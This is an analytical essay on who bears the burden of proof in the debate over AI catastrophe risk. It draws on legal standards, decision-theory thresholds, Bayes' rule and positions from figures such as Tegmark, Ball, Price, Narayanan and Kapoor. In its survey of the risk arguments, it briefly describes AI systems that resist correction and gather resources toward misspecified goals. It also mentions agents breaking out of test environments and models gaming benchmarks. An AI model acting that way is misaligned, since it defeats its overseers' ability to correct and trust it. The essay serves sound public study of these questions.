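# The Burden of Proof in the AI Risk Debate

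## What a burden of proof is and what the two sides disagree about

A burden of proof is the duty to support a claim. Whoever has the duty and fails to meet it loses the point. Courts assign this burden by rule. People who debate whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have no agreed rule, and much of their argument is about who has to prove what.

A debate in late 2025 between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball is typical. Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It had just called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public wanted it. Ball had helped to write the White House's AI policy. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode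 *Superintelligence*, Tegmark argued that a company with a powerful new system should have to convince independent experts that the system will not, for example, overthrow the US government. If the company can't, it should come back when it can. Ball answered that such a regime has enormous drawbacks, that anyone who wants one faces "a high burden of proof", and that nobody has yet met it.

So Ball and Tegmark each told the other to make his case first. When the host asked for probabilities, Ball put the chance that AI systems take over and kill people in large numbers at about 0.01%. He later said he had made the figure up on the spot because he thinks the concept is unserious. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if nothing like a drug regulator oversees AI. A gap that wide will not close soon, so what happens in the meantime matters a great deal.

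### What proponents predict, and who doubts them

Proponents here are people who think an AI catastrophe is likely enough to call for action now. By catastrophe they mean human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death, and they do not always say which. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main routes to catastrophe in the literature. In the first, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, which leads to something like an engineered pathogen. In the second, designers fail to specify what they want, and the system protects itself and gathers resources because almost any goal is easier to reach that way. Once it is far more capable than people, it resists correction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest version of the argument, that if researchers build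 superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is extinction. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) allows that people could instead lose power gradually. Many proponents give lower odds than *The Problem* does. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton estimates a 10–20% chance of extinction, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

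Skeptics deny all this or hold that nobody has shown it. Some doubt that AI will become capable enough. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes researchers who think current methods cannot reach general intelligence on their own, citing weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and causal reasoning. This objection has narrowed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made it, but Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. He rejects the inference that it will then kill everyone.

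Other skeptics expect institutions to adapt. Ball doesn't doubt AI's capabilities, and he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years. But in the debate with Tegmark, he objected that forecasters treat AI as a meteor about to strike a society that does nothing in response. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, takes a similar view of the recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blames bad engineering and calls the incidents "totally preventable".

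Another group, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, thinks the harms of existing systems, such as misinformation, biased outputs and lost privacy, matter more. They say talk of extinction distracts from these harms and benefits the AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument and find its causal step unsupported. Although investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of extinction does. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that the worry is common well outside the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Even if the distraction argument were sound, it would bear on where attention and money should go, not on whether the prediction is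 true, since a true warning can also be a distraction.

### Burdens in court

Most of the vocabulary comes from law. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to convince the jury that the defendant is guilty, and a jury that remains undecided must acquit. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker or have them rule against you. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be, which in a criminal trial is strong enough to leave no reasonable doubt. The *default* is the outcome when nobody has met a burden, in this case acquittal. Walton (1988) explains in *Burden of Proof* that the law favours the defendant because it counts convicting the innocent as a worse injustice than freeing the guilty.

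His civil example is a woman who sues a dry cleaner over a lost dress. She has no receipt, and the cleaner's books have no record of the dress. She loses, although nobody has proved that she never handed it in. The usual civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence, is lower than the criminal one. She needs to show only that her story is more likely true than not, but if the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses. (American courts also recognise a standard between the two, "clear and convincing evidence".) If she had brought no evidence, the judge could have ended the case before the cleaner responded, because she would have failed to meet the *burden of production*, the duty to bring enough evidence for a question to be considered.

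The burdens of production and persuasion can fall on different people. In England and most American states, a defendant who pleads self-defence must point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove the plea beyond reasonable doubt. A *presumption* lets a court infer one thing from another until contrary evidence turns up. If someone disappears and nobody hears from them for more than seven years, a court presumes they are dead unless there is evidence that they are alive.

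People who argue about AI seldom say which of these they mean. An online essay, *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, sets out premises for the conclusion that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, then asks dissenters which premise they reject. Its stated targets are people who think the subject isn't worth discussing, so it attempts to meet a burden of production. Ball is willing to discuss the subject, but he holds proponents to a burden of persuasion, at a high standard, for one expensive policy. An argument can show that the topic deserves discussion and still fall far short of justifying a licensing regime.

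### Presumption and the movement of burdens

Richard Whately, an Anglican archbishop and logician, applied the legal terms to argument in general. His *Elements of Rhetoric* (1836) defines a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that a claim stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. This has nothing to do with how probable the claim is. The law presumes a prisoner innocent without supposing that most prisoners are. Whately compares the party with the presumption to troops in a fortress, who need only repel attacks and would be foolish to march out and fight in the open.

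Whately found a presumption in favour of every existing institution, because "a change is not a good in itself", and a presumption against any opinion contrary to the prevailing one. He also saw that presumptions can conflict. Someone who wants a restriction lifted is asking for a change, and so seems to bear the burden of proof. But he says every restriction is in itself an evil, so its defenders can fairly be required to show that it is necessary.

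Ball's position follows Whately's rules almost exactly, since a licensing regime would be both a change and a restriction. Tegmark could use the same rules to answer that superintelligence would be a far greater change than any statute. Which of them is right depends on what counts as the status quo, and Whately's rules do not settle that. Awkwardly, the rules also favour whatever has become established. In Whately's own favourite example, the first Christians bore the burden of proof, but by his day it lay on those who denied the religion's divine origin, because Christianity now existed. By the same reasoning, companies that sell unapproved AI models for long enough acquire a presumption in favour of selling them. This may be tolerable as a rule about who speaks first, but it does not show what is true.

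Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, holds that the burden of proof can shift during a dialogue. In his account, the burden sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. Part of it is global, meaning it applies to the whole dialogue. That part depends on what each side has undertaken to prove, the rules, how plausible each thesis is at the start (where skeptics invoke Carl Sagan's maxim about extraordinary claims), and special presumptions such as safety. For example, a doctor in an unclear emergency presumes that the patient is in danger.

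The rest of the burden of proof is local, which means that individual moves in the argument create it. In Walton's example, a member of parliament asks why his constituents are the targets of "savage" cutbacks. A minister who replies by describing the retraining scheme leaves the word "savage" unchallenged. He should have asked the questioner to justify it, because whoever makes an assertion must prove it, even when the assertion is part of a question.

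Walton also separates a dispute, in which each party has a thesis and must argue for it, from an exchange in which one party has a thesis and the other merely doubts it and has nothing to prove. This distinction is more useful for the AI debate than anything in Whately. A skeptic who says only that the case for catastrophe has gaps is a doubter in this sense. One who says that the chance is 0.01%, or who has "zero concerns", has a thesis and owes reasons for it. Ball took both positions in the same conversation. Proponents also differ in how much they have to prove. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that extinction deserves attention "if only to make sure" that its probability is infinitesimal. That claim needs far less support than the one made by Bensinger and colleagues, who call extinction the expected outcome.

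### Belief, action and permission

The debate runs together three questions: what to believe about the danger, what to do about it, and what the law should permit.

Walton gives an example that separates the first two questions. Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He has no grounds for believing that it is, but he should handle it as though it were. Bodlović (2020) argues more generally that presumptions about what is true and presumptions about what to do involve different notions of burden of proof, so a single account of both is at best ambiguous. One reader who responded to *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* also treated the questions separately. The reader disputed the probability, then argued that AI risk is a poor use of effort anyway, because plenty of people already work on it and nobody can study a technology that does not exist.

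Permission is also different, because a law binds people who disagree with it and officials have to administer it. Ball fears that established industries would use an AI licensing body against useful technology that threatens jobs. Someone could share that fear and still think extinction is fairly likely.

One person can therefore bear the burden on one question and be free of it on another. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On the question of whether to believe this, Marcus puts the burden on Coxon, who in Marcus's view has not explained how superintelligent machines would manage to wipe out humanity. But in slides for a 2023 talk, Marcus called for AI systems to go through something like the preapproval that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for drugs before they go into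 widespread use. Under such a rule, the developer would have to make the case for safety before wide release even if Coxon's theory of extinction were worthless, and Coxon would not have to prove anything.

### Arguing from what nobody has proved

An argument from ignorance treats the lack of proof for a claim as proof of its opposite. Someone makes this argument if they conclude that advanced AI is safe because nobody has shown that it will kill us, or that it will kill us because nobody has shown that it is safe. Both inferences fail because the evidence may be missing.

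Walton shows, though, that the same form of argument is sometimes reasonable. If the FBI investigates Bob thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a spy, it is plausible that he is not one. How plausible depends on how thorough the investigation was. Suppose Bob began with a 10% chance of being a spy and the investigation never accuses the innocent. Finding nothing cuts that chance to about 1% if the investigation would catch nine spies out of ten, but only to about 8% if it would catch two out of ten.

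Investigations of AI look more like the weak kind. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to game the companies' benchmarks. A test that finds no danger is therefore weak evidence of safety. The lack of good methods also limits what proponents can argue. If no available method could prove even a harmless superintelligence harmless, such a proof would be missing whether or not the danger is real, so its absence should not raise anyone's estimate of the risk.

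Courts routinely argue from ignorance without committing a fallacy, because a rule says who loses when proof is lacking. The customer with no receipt loses to the dry cleaner, even if he can't prove she never came in. Much of what sounds fallacious in the AI debate relies on an unstated rule of this kind. According to a transcript published by the newsletter Pekingnology, the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi said at a 2026 event that superintelligence should stop because there is as yet no scientific evidence or practical way to keep it safe enough. This would be an invalid inference about what superintelligence would do, but it is a sound argument about what to do if one accepts that the default is not to build, a premise that needs its own argument.

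### Whether anyone should carry the burden at all

Some people who discuss an AI pause would rather drop the phrase "burden of proof." They object that assigning the burden to the other side ends the conversation, because it leaves one party with nothing to do. They also object that it assumes a comparison without defending it. For example, someone who says that advocates of vaccination bear the burden because putting things into the body is unusual has already decided how to classify vaccines. They would have each side state and defend its prior, meaning its estimate before considering the evidence at hand. The case for or against a pause could start from the record of new technologies in general, from a comparison with an approaching meteor, or from polls of experts. Each starting point gives a different answer, and people can argue about which is apt.

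The usual objection is that anyone can claim any prior. A man who says he saw a unicorn can report a high prior for unicorns, and telling him that he bears the burden of proof is a way of saying that he shouldn't hold that prior. This objection seems weak, because the proposal asks people to defend their priors and he could not defend his.

The proposal is sound for belief, and much talk about burdens would be clearer as talk about priors. It is less useful for action and of very little use for permission. Two people with different priors can disagree indefinitely, but a regulator has to decide whether a company may release a finished model, and there has to be a legal rule for what happens if experts are still divided on the day the company wants to release it.

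## How the cost of error sets the standard of proof

A regulator ruling on a new AI model while experts disagree can make two mistakes. She can hold back a harmless system or let through one that causes a catastrophe. The certainty she needs about the danger before she acts should depend on how bad each mistake would be.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that restraint, such as a delay or a ban, would certainly avert the catastrophe if the danger is real. Let C be the cost of needless restraint, mainly the benefits people go without. Let L be the loss from the catastrophe minus the cost of the restraint that would have averted it. Let p be the probability that the danger is real.

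If the regulator restrains the system, she is mistaken only if it was harmless, so her expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C. If she lets it through, she is mistaken only if it was dangerous, and the expected cost is p × L. She should therefore restrain it when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is a standard of proof written as a probability. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in an ordinary civil case. If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as needless restraint, the threshold is 1%. The same formula applies to a criminal trial, with conviction in place of restraint. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, C is 10 and L is 1, so the jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

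John Kaplan, an American law professor, proposed this way of setting the standard in a 1968 article on decision theory and fact-finding. *The Uncertainty of Proof* (Ligertwood, 1976) restates the derivation and shows how much the standard depends on the ratio of the costs. A British law reform committee had declared that convicting the guilty is as much in the public interest as acquitting the innocent. If so, Kaplan's formula would let a jury convict at any probability of guilt above 50%.

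Ligertwood also explains why criminal courts don't let juries make this calculation. Suppose there has been a spate of burglaries, and the accused is unemployed, with a bad record and no family to support. If he is the burglar, acquitting him would do great harm. If he isn't, a jury might think that convicting him would do little harm and still deter the real burglar. The formula would then allow a conviction on slight evidence. Courts avoid this by fixing the criminal standard of proof in advance and asking the jury only about the facts. Kaplan himself approved of hiding a defendant's criminal record from jurors, although it would rationally affect their calculation, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*.

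For AI, the standard of proof should be set for a whole class of cases before anyone looks at the evidence in any one of them. Otherwise, people who want restraint can raise their estimate of L until whatever evidence they have is sufficient, and people who oppose it can raise their estimate of C until the same evidence is insufficient.

A murder trial is also an imperfect model because it concerns a past act. Preventive sanctions against people who may commit crimes in future are a closer parallel. In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) writes that the standard of proof for such sanctions is an open question in various legal systems, and that some writers would settle it with a calculation like Kaplan's.

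### Acting on a danger that is probably not real

Hazardous products are an even closer comparison. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, imagines a drug that relieves nausea in pregnancy but may cause birth defects. Ten million women each gain $30 from it after costs, or $300 million in total. If the drug is harmful, it injures 1,000 children at a cost of $1 million each. Withdrawing a harmless drug therefore wastes $300 million, while leaving a harmful one on sale costs $1 billion minus the $300 million of relief, or $700 million. Withdrawal has the lower expected cost when the probability of harm exceeds 300/1,000, or 30%, so a court that puts that probability at 45% should rule against the manufacturer even though the drug is probably harmless.

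A low threshold brings many false alarms. Page considers 1,000 cases with that 30% threshold. The probability of harm is 10% in 300 of them, 40% in 500 and 80% in 200. The court acts against the 700 products in the last two groups, and it should expect 340 false alarms and 30 missed harms. If every product has the costs of the nausea drug, these errors cost $123 billion in total. They would cost $173 billion if the court waited until harm was more likely than not. With a threshold of 1%, nearly all the alarms a regulator acts on could be false and the policy could still be right. A run of false alarms is a reason to lower the next estimate of p, but it does not show that the threshold was too low.

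Page also considers a court that is unsure what the probability is, as people who listen to both sides of the AI debate usually are. The court should use the average of the candidate probabilities, weighted by how credible each one is. Suppose a regulator with a 1% threshold is 90% confident that the risk is 0.01%, but gives a 10% chance that it is 20%. Her weighted average is about 2%, which is above her threshold, so she should act even though she thinks the risk is very probably below it. Page warns that a court that asks only whether the risk is more likely than not to be below the threshold will be too lax when the evidence is weak and the possible harm is severe.

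### Stakes and belief

The philosopher Richard Rudner had already made the same point about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how unlikely an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan Project's scientists would set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

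One objection is that scientists can report a probability and leave others to decide what to do. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so the same problem arises. He is partly right, because somebody has to decide when an estimate is good enough to publish, and it makes sense to check more carefully when lives depend on it. But high stakes are no reason to move the estimate up or down, just as the danger of Larry's gun was no evidence that it was loaded. If a scientist raises an estimate of extinction risk because extinction would be terrible, and a regulator then applies a low threshold for the same reason, they have counted the loss twice.

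### Price's "Big Bang, Low Bar"

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and former academic director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applies this reasoning to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He objects to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

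His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied elastic seals called O-rings for the booster rockets, warned managers that the seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first. A NASA official then asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and the managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

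Price also mentions the captain of the *Titanic*, who did not slow down despite warnings of icebergs. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas: emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients so as to miss very few real ones, while criminal courts acquit some guilty people so as to convict very few innocent ones. He says the burden of proof is rightly unequal in both places because one kind of error is worse than the other.

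Price then applies the principle to AI. Wrongly dismissing the risk could lead to eight billion deaths, and leading researchers, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, think the probability is far from tiny. Price therefore argues that the bar for setting their concerns aside is "exceedingly high", and that people should be sceptical of anyone who is too dismissive, including experts. To suggest how high, he uses commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on what is acceptable for AI risks that threaten the species.

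The principle follows from the threshold formula as long as C stays the same, but Price says very little about C. C is easy to overlook in his examples because slowing a ship or waiting for warmer weather does little harm. The examples are also famous because the warnings came true, and people tend to forget the launches that engineers delayed unnecessarily.

The aviation figure shows what this leaves out. A threshold of one in 10 million is correct only if L is about 10 million times C. If L is eight billion deaths, C is the equivalent of about 800 deaths. Price's bar therefore suits measures that would do no more harm than that if they proved needless, and a programme of research and testing could easily qualify. A long halt to a technology that might have sped up medical research could do far more harm. (Counting future generations as well would make L larger and allow a larger C.)

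The figure of eight billion lives also applies only to extinction. If a proponent fears mass death short of extinction, L is smaller and the required probability is higher.

Skeptics will mostly dispute the claim about probability. Price concedes that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that worries Russell, and that there are major figures on both sides of the AI debate. He answers the complaint that no objective probabilities exist for AI by arguing that the shuttle had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risks always have to rely on rough expert judgement. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for statistics, but it doesn't show that the experts who warn about AI are right. That depends partly on how probable such a catastrophe was before they offered their evidence.

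Price also answers an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a large enough loss justifies acting on any probability, however small, then someone can block anything by inventing a large enough loss. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Hinton's estimate, for example, is 10–20%. But this reply makes the argument depend on believable expert estimates as well as on the size of the loss.

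Price's conclusion is right if "setting aside" means refusing to discuss or study the problem, because discussion and study take few resources. But opponents of a ban don't necessarily have to meet the same standard of proof. Dean Ball's improvised figure of 0.01%, for example, is a thousand times too high to dismiss by the aviation standard, but a hundred times too low to justify a measure with a threshold of 1%. Someone who accepted that figure could support AI safety research and oppose a licensing regime without contradiction.

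The advice to be sceptical of dismissive experts is better supported. An expert who is 99% sure there is no risk, but would put it at 10% if that view were wrong, should report a risk of 0.1% rather than zero.

### When the costs are in dispute

The threshold depends on C and L, which people can't agree on, and small changes in them matter. If each woman in Page's example gained $90 from the nausea drug instead of $30, the threshold would rise from 30% to 90%. If she gained more than $100, the drug should stay on sale even if it certainly caused the birth defects. Nobody can estimate the benefits of future AI nearly as precisely as those of relief from nausea, and people also disagree about values, such as whether L should include everyone who would have been born later.

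One can still use the formula to infer C from a person's position. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and opposes a measure that would prevent it must think that C is more than a ninth of L. Even if only people now alive count, that makes needless restraint as bad as nearly 900 million deaths, which is hard to defend. At 0.01%, the figure is about 800,000 deaths, and a long ban on a technology that might have cured common diseases could plausibly do that much harm. Disagreement about the harm of needless restraint is therefore not a good reason for someone who accepts a high probability of extinction to oppose restraint that works, though it can decide the question for someone with a very low estimate.

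### When restraint fails or does harm

Restraint may not work. A country could ban a system and see another country build it. Let s be the probability that restraint averts the catastrophe if the danger is real, and assume the restraint costs C whether or not it works. The threshold becomes:

p > C / (s × (C + L))

When a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as needless restraint, the threshold is 1% if restraint always works, 2% if it works half the time and 10% if it works one time in ten. If it works one time in a hundred, the threshold reaches 100% and restraint is never justified. Proponents of a ban therefore have to show both that a catastrophe is likely enough and that a ban is likely enough to prevent it, and evidence that AI is dangerous supports only the first claim. They can reply that the chance of success depends on the policy. If a ban in one country would probably fail, that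 is a reason to seek an international agreement, although the agreement might have greater downsides.

Restraint may also cause a catastrophe. A ban might hand the lead to a less careful developer, for example, or delay defences against an engineered pathogen. Let r be the probability that it causes an additional catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. The threshold is then:

p > (C / (C + L) + r) / s

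If restraint works half the time and has a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe, the original 1% threshold becomes 4%. However large L is, the threshold in this example cannot fall below r/s, which is 2%. This is a better defence against Pascal's mugging than Price's, because it works even when nobody trusts the probability estimates. It also limits his slogan, since a big bang justifies a low bar only for measures that are very unlikely to cause a big bang themselves. Research and testing probably meet that condition, but proponents of a worldwide ban would have to show that a ban does too.

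### What remains of the burden of proof

Someone who weighs probabilities and consequences seems to have little use for a burden of proof. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that scholars of argument had taken the notion from law in a "hasty transference". A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a verdict, but people discussing a question may only want to become more or less confident of the answer, without needing their confidence to pass any particular level.

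*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) answers Hahn and Oaksford with an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A property owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and another person opposes it. The investor will pay only if convinced that the property is profitable. If he stays in doubt, the owner loses, even if the opponent says nothing. The owner bears what Wigmore calls the risk of non-persuasion, even though no court is involved. But the investor has a decision to make, so the example does not refute Hahn and Oaksford's point about pure discussion.

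Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that who bears the burden depends on what people are trying to achieve. When the aim is truth, the burden is in general "on all of us alike". Unequal burdens make sense when people care more about avoiding one kind of error than another. In their example, a handyman's ladder is too short to reach some gutters, and the homeowner offers his own. The homeowner has to show that his ladder is safe, because a fall would be much worse than dirty gutters.

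Dare and Kingsbury also describe what can go wrong when scientists give an established theory the benefit of the doubt. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence for a bacterial cause in 1983, and a controlled trial confirmed the bacterium's role in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the profession placed too heavy a burden on the new theory. They accept, as a partial defence, that the existing treatment worked and was safe while the antibiotics had side effects. That was a reason to delay prescribing antibiotics, but not to delay accepting that a bacterium caused ulcers. Similarly, a skeptic can fairly demand more evidence before supporting an AI ban than before raising an estimate of the risk.

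Even someone who only weighs probabilities and the costs of error needs evidence to estimate those probabilities, and must still settle who should gather it. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish the duty to have evidence for one's view from the duty to provide it to others. Everyone with an opinion about AI risk has the first duty, but the second can fall more heavily on one side, even when everybody wants only the truth, because some people can produce the evidence more easily.

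Dare and Kingsbury give two examples of such rules. Taxpayers have to prove their income because they keep the records. Buyers of used cars have to look for faults themselves, although the seller knows the car better, because the seller has a motive to keep quiet. Like the taxpayer, an AI company holds the records of how its models behaved in tests, and like the seller, it has a commercial reason not to look too hard for problems. This suggests that the company should hand over its records and that outsiders should also look for problems.

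The handyman stays on the ground while the owner looks for proof that the ladder is safe. This waiting is also a form of restraint, so the same formula applies, with the cost of the delay in place of C. If the threshold for a ban is 1% and a short delay costs a hundredth as much as the ban, the threshold for the delay is about 0.01%, provided that an inspection during the delay would be certain to find the danger. Cotra's observation that there are no settled methods for such inspections suggests that it would not be. If the inspection had a one-in-ten chance of success, the threshold would be 0.1%, still far below the 1% needed for a ban. But a regulator who extends the delay whenever the results are inconclusive will eventually impose the costs of a ban, and will then need enough evidence to justify one.

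## Whether predictions of AI catastrophe are extraordinary claims

Many skeptics think that any estimate of the probability that the danger is real should start very low. They appeal to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos* while discussing reports of alien visitors. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had published nearly the same sentence in the 1970s, and the idea is much older.

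### From Hume to Bayes' rule

In his essay *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume advised comparing how unlikely a reported miracle is with how unlikely it is that the witness is lying or mistaken. He argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event.

Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The reports were true, but Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly because they resembled nothing the prince had experienced. Hume conceded in a footnote that a man who had seen water only in a warm country had no experience of what it does in a cold one.

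Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a numerical example of this in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who is right nine times in ten says it was white. The chance that it was white is under 1%, because in 1,000 such draws the witness would correctly report white about once and wrongly report it about 100 times.

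Now suppose the urn holds tickets numbered from 1 to 1,000, and the same witness reports number 79. Drawing 79 was as improbable as drawing the white ball, but the report is 90% likely to be true if a mistaken witness is equally likely to name any of the other numbers. Such a witness would rarely say 79. So an improbable claim needs evidence that people would rarely come across if the claim were false, and ordinary evidence can be enough.

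Bayes' rule combines the two considerations:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the prior probability of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to 100 to 999, which is a probability of about 9%. That is too low to justify believing the prediction, but well above the 1% threshold for action in the earlier example. The ratio would have to exceed 999 to make the catastrophe more likely than not, but a ratio of a little over 10 would be enough to pass the 1% threshold.

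With a prior of one in a million, the same evidence would give only 0.01%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the prior.

### The skeptic's argument

The argument from Sagan's maxim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim with a very low prior probability needs evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false.
2. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe has a very low prior probability.
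3. Nobody has produced such evidence.
4. So people should not believe the claim.

The first premise follows from Bayes' rule. The conclusion is only about what to believe, so someone could accept it and still favour precautions. The second premise usually gets the least defence, though it needs the most. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls the claim "very unlikely and speculative". Her reason is that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values such as the wrongness of killing everyone. But that is also a prediction about a kind of system nobody has seen, so it needs evidence too.

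The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the hypothesis that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs strong support. He also gives three reasons to doubt that AI will improve this way. First, good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Second, one slow step can hold up a whole process. Third, exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, such as in chess. Thorstad concludes that the main philosophical arguments for the hypothesis don't overcome these obstacles.

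This is a good model for how to defend a low prior, because it explains what would have to go unusually well for the prediction to come true. Part of it is now out of date. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, AI could supply the extra researchers that each new idea requires, although it would still have to wait for chips and experiments. The larger limitation is that a catastrophe doesn't require an intelligence explosion. People could still lose control of AI if it took 30 years to become far more capable than them, and a terrorist could misuse AI that never improves itself.

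Skeptics also point to the record of doomsday predictions. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Miller's failure is weak evidence about predictions that aren't based on prophecy. Counting failed predictions of extinction is also misleading in general, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Ehrlich's failure is more instructive. He predicted mass death, which people could have survived and recorded, and he was wrong partly because farmers adopted higher-yielding crops. Dean Ball similarly criticizes AI forecasts for leaving out how society responds.

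Even a long record of failed prophecies may not imply a very low chance that the next one will come true. Laplace proposed that if something has never happened in n trials, its chance of happening on the next is 1/(n + 2). By this rule, a prophecy that follows 98 failures has a 1% chance of coming true. The rule is crude and arguably sets the chance too high. A skeptic could also get a lower figure by counting more failed prophecies, but the figure would then depend on how many there had been and hardly at all on AI.

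### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody knows the probability of extinction well enough for governments to use it. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones because they have a physical theory that connects the two. Nobody has such a theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have only their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

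Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

Past accuracy can't show which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters a thousandfold without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this happens, because people who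 think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. "The burden of evidence is thus asymmetric," they write, because people use high estimates of the risk to justify restrictions.

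They are right that a 3% estimate of extinction deserves much less trust than an insurer's 3% estimate. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. A reader of the essay reasonably asked how its authors could be so unsure about the risk and yet say that restrictions would probably increase it. They base their asymmetric burden of proof on the liberal principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could accept that principle and still think extinction quite likely, so it doesn't show that the prior is low.

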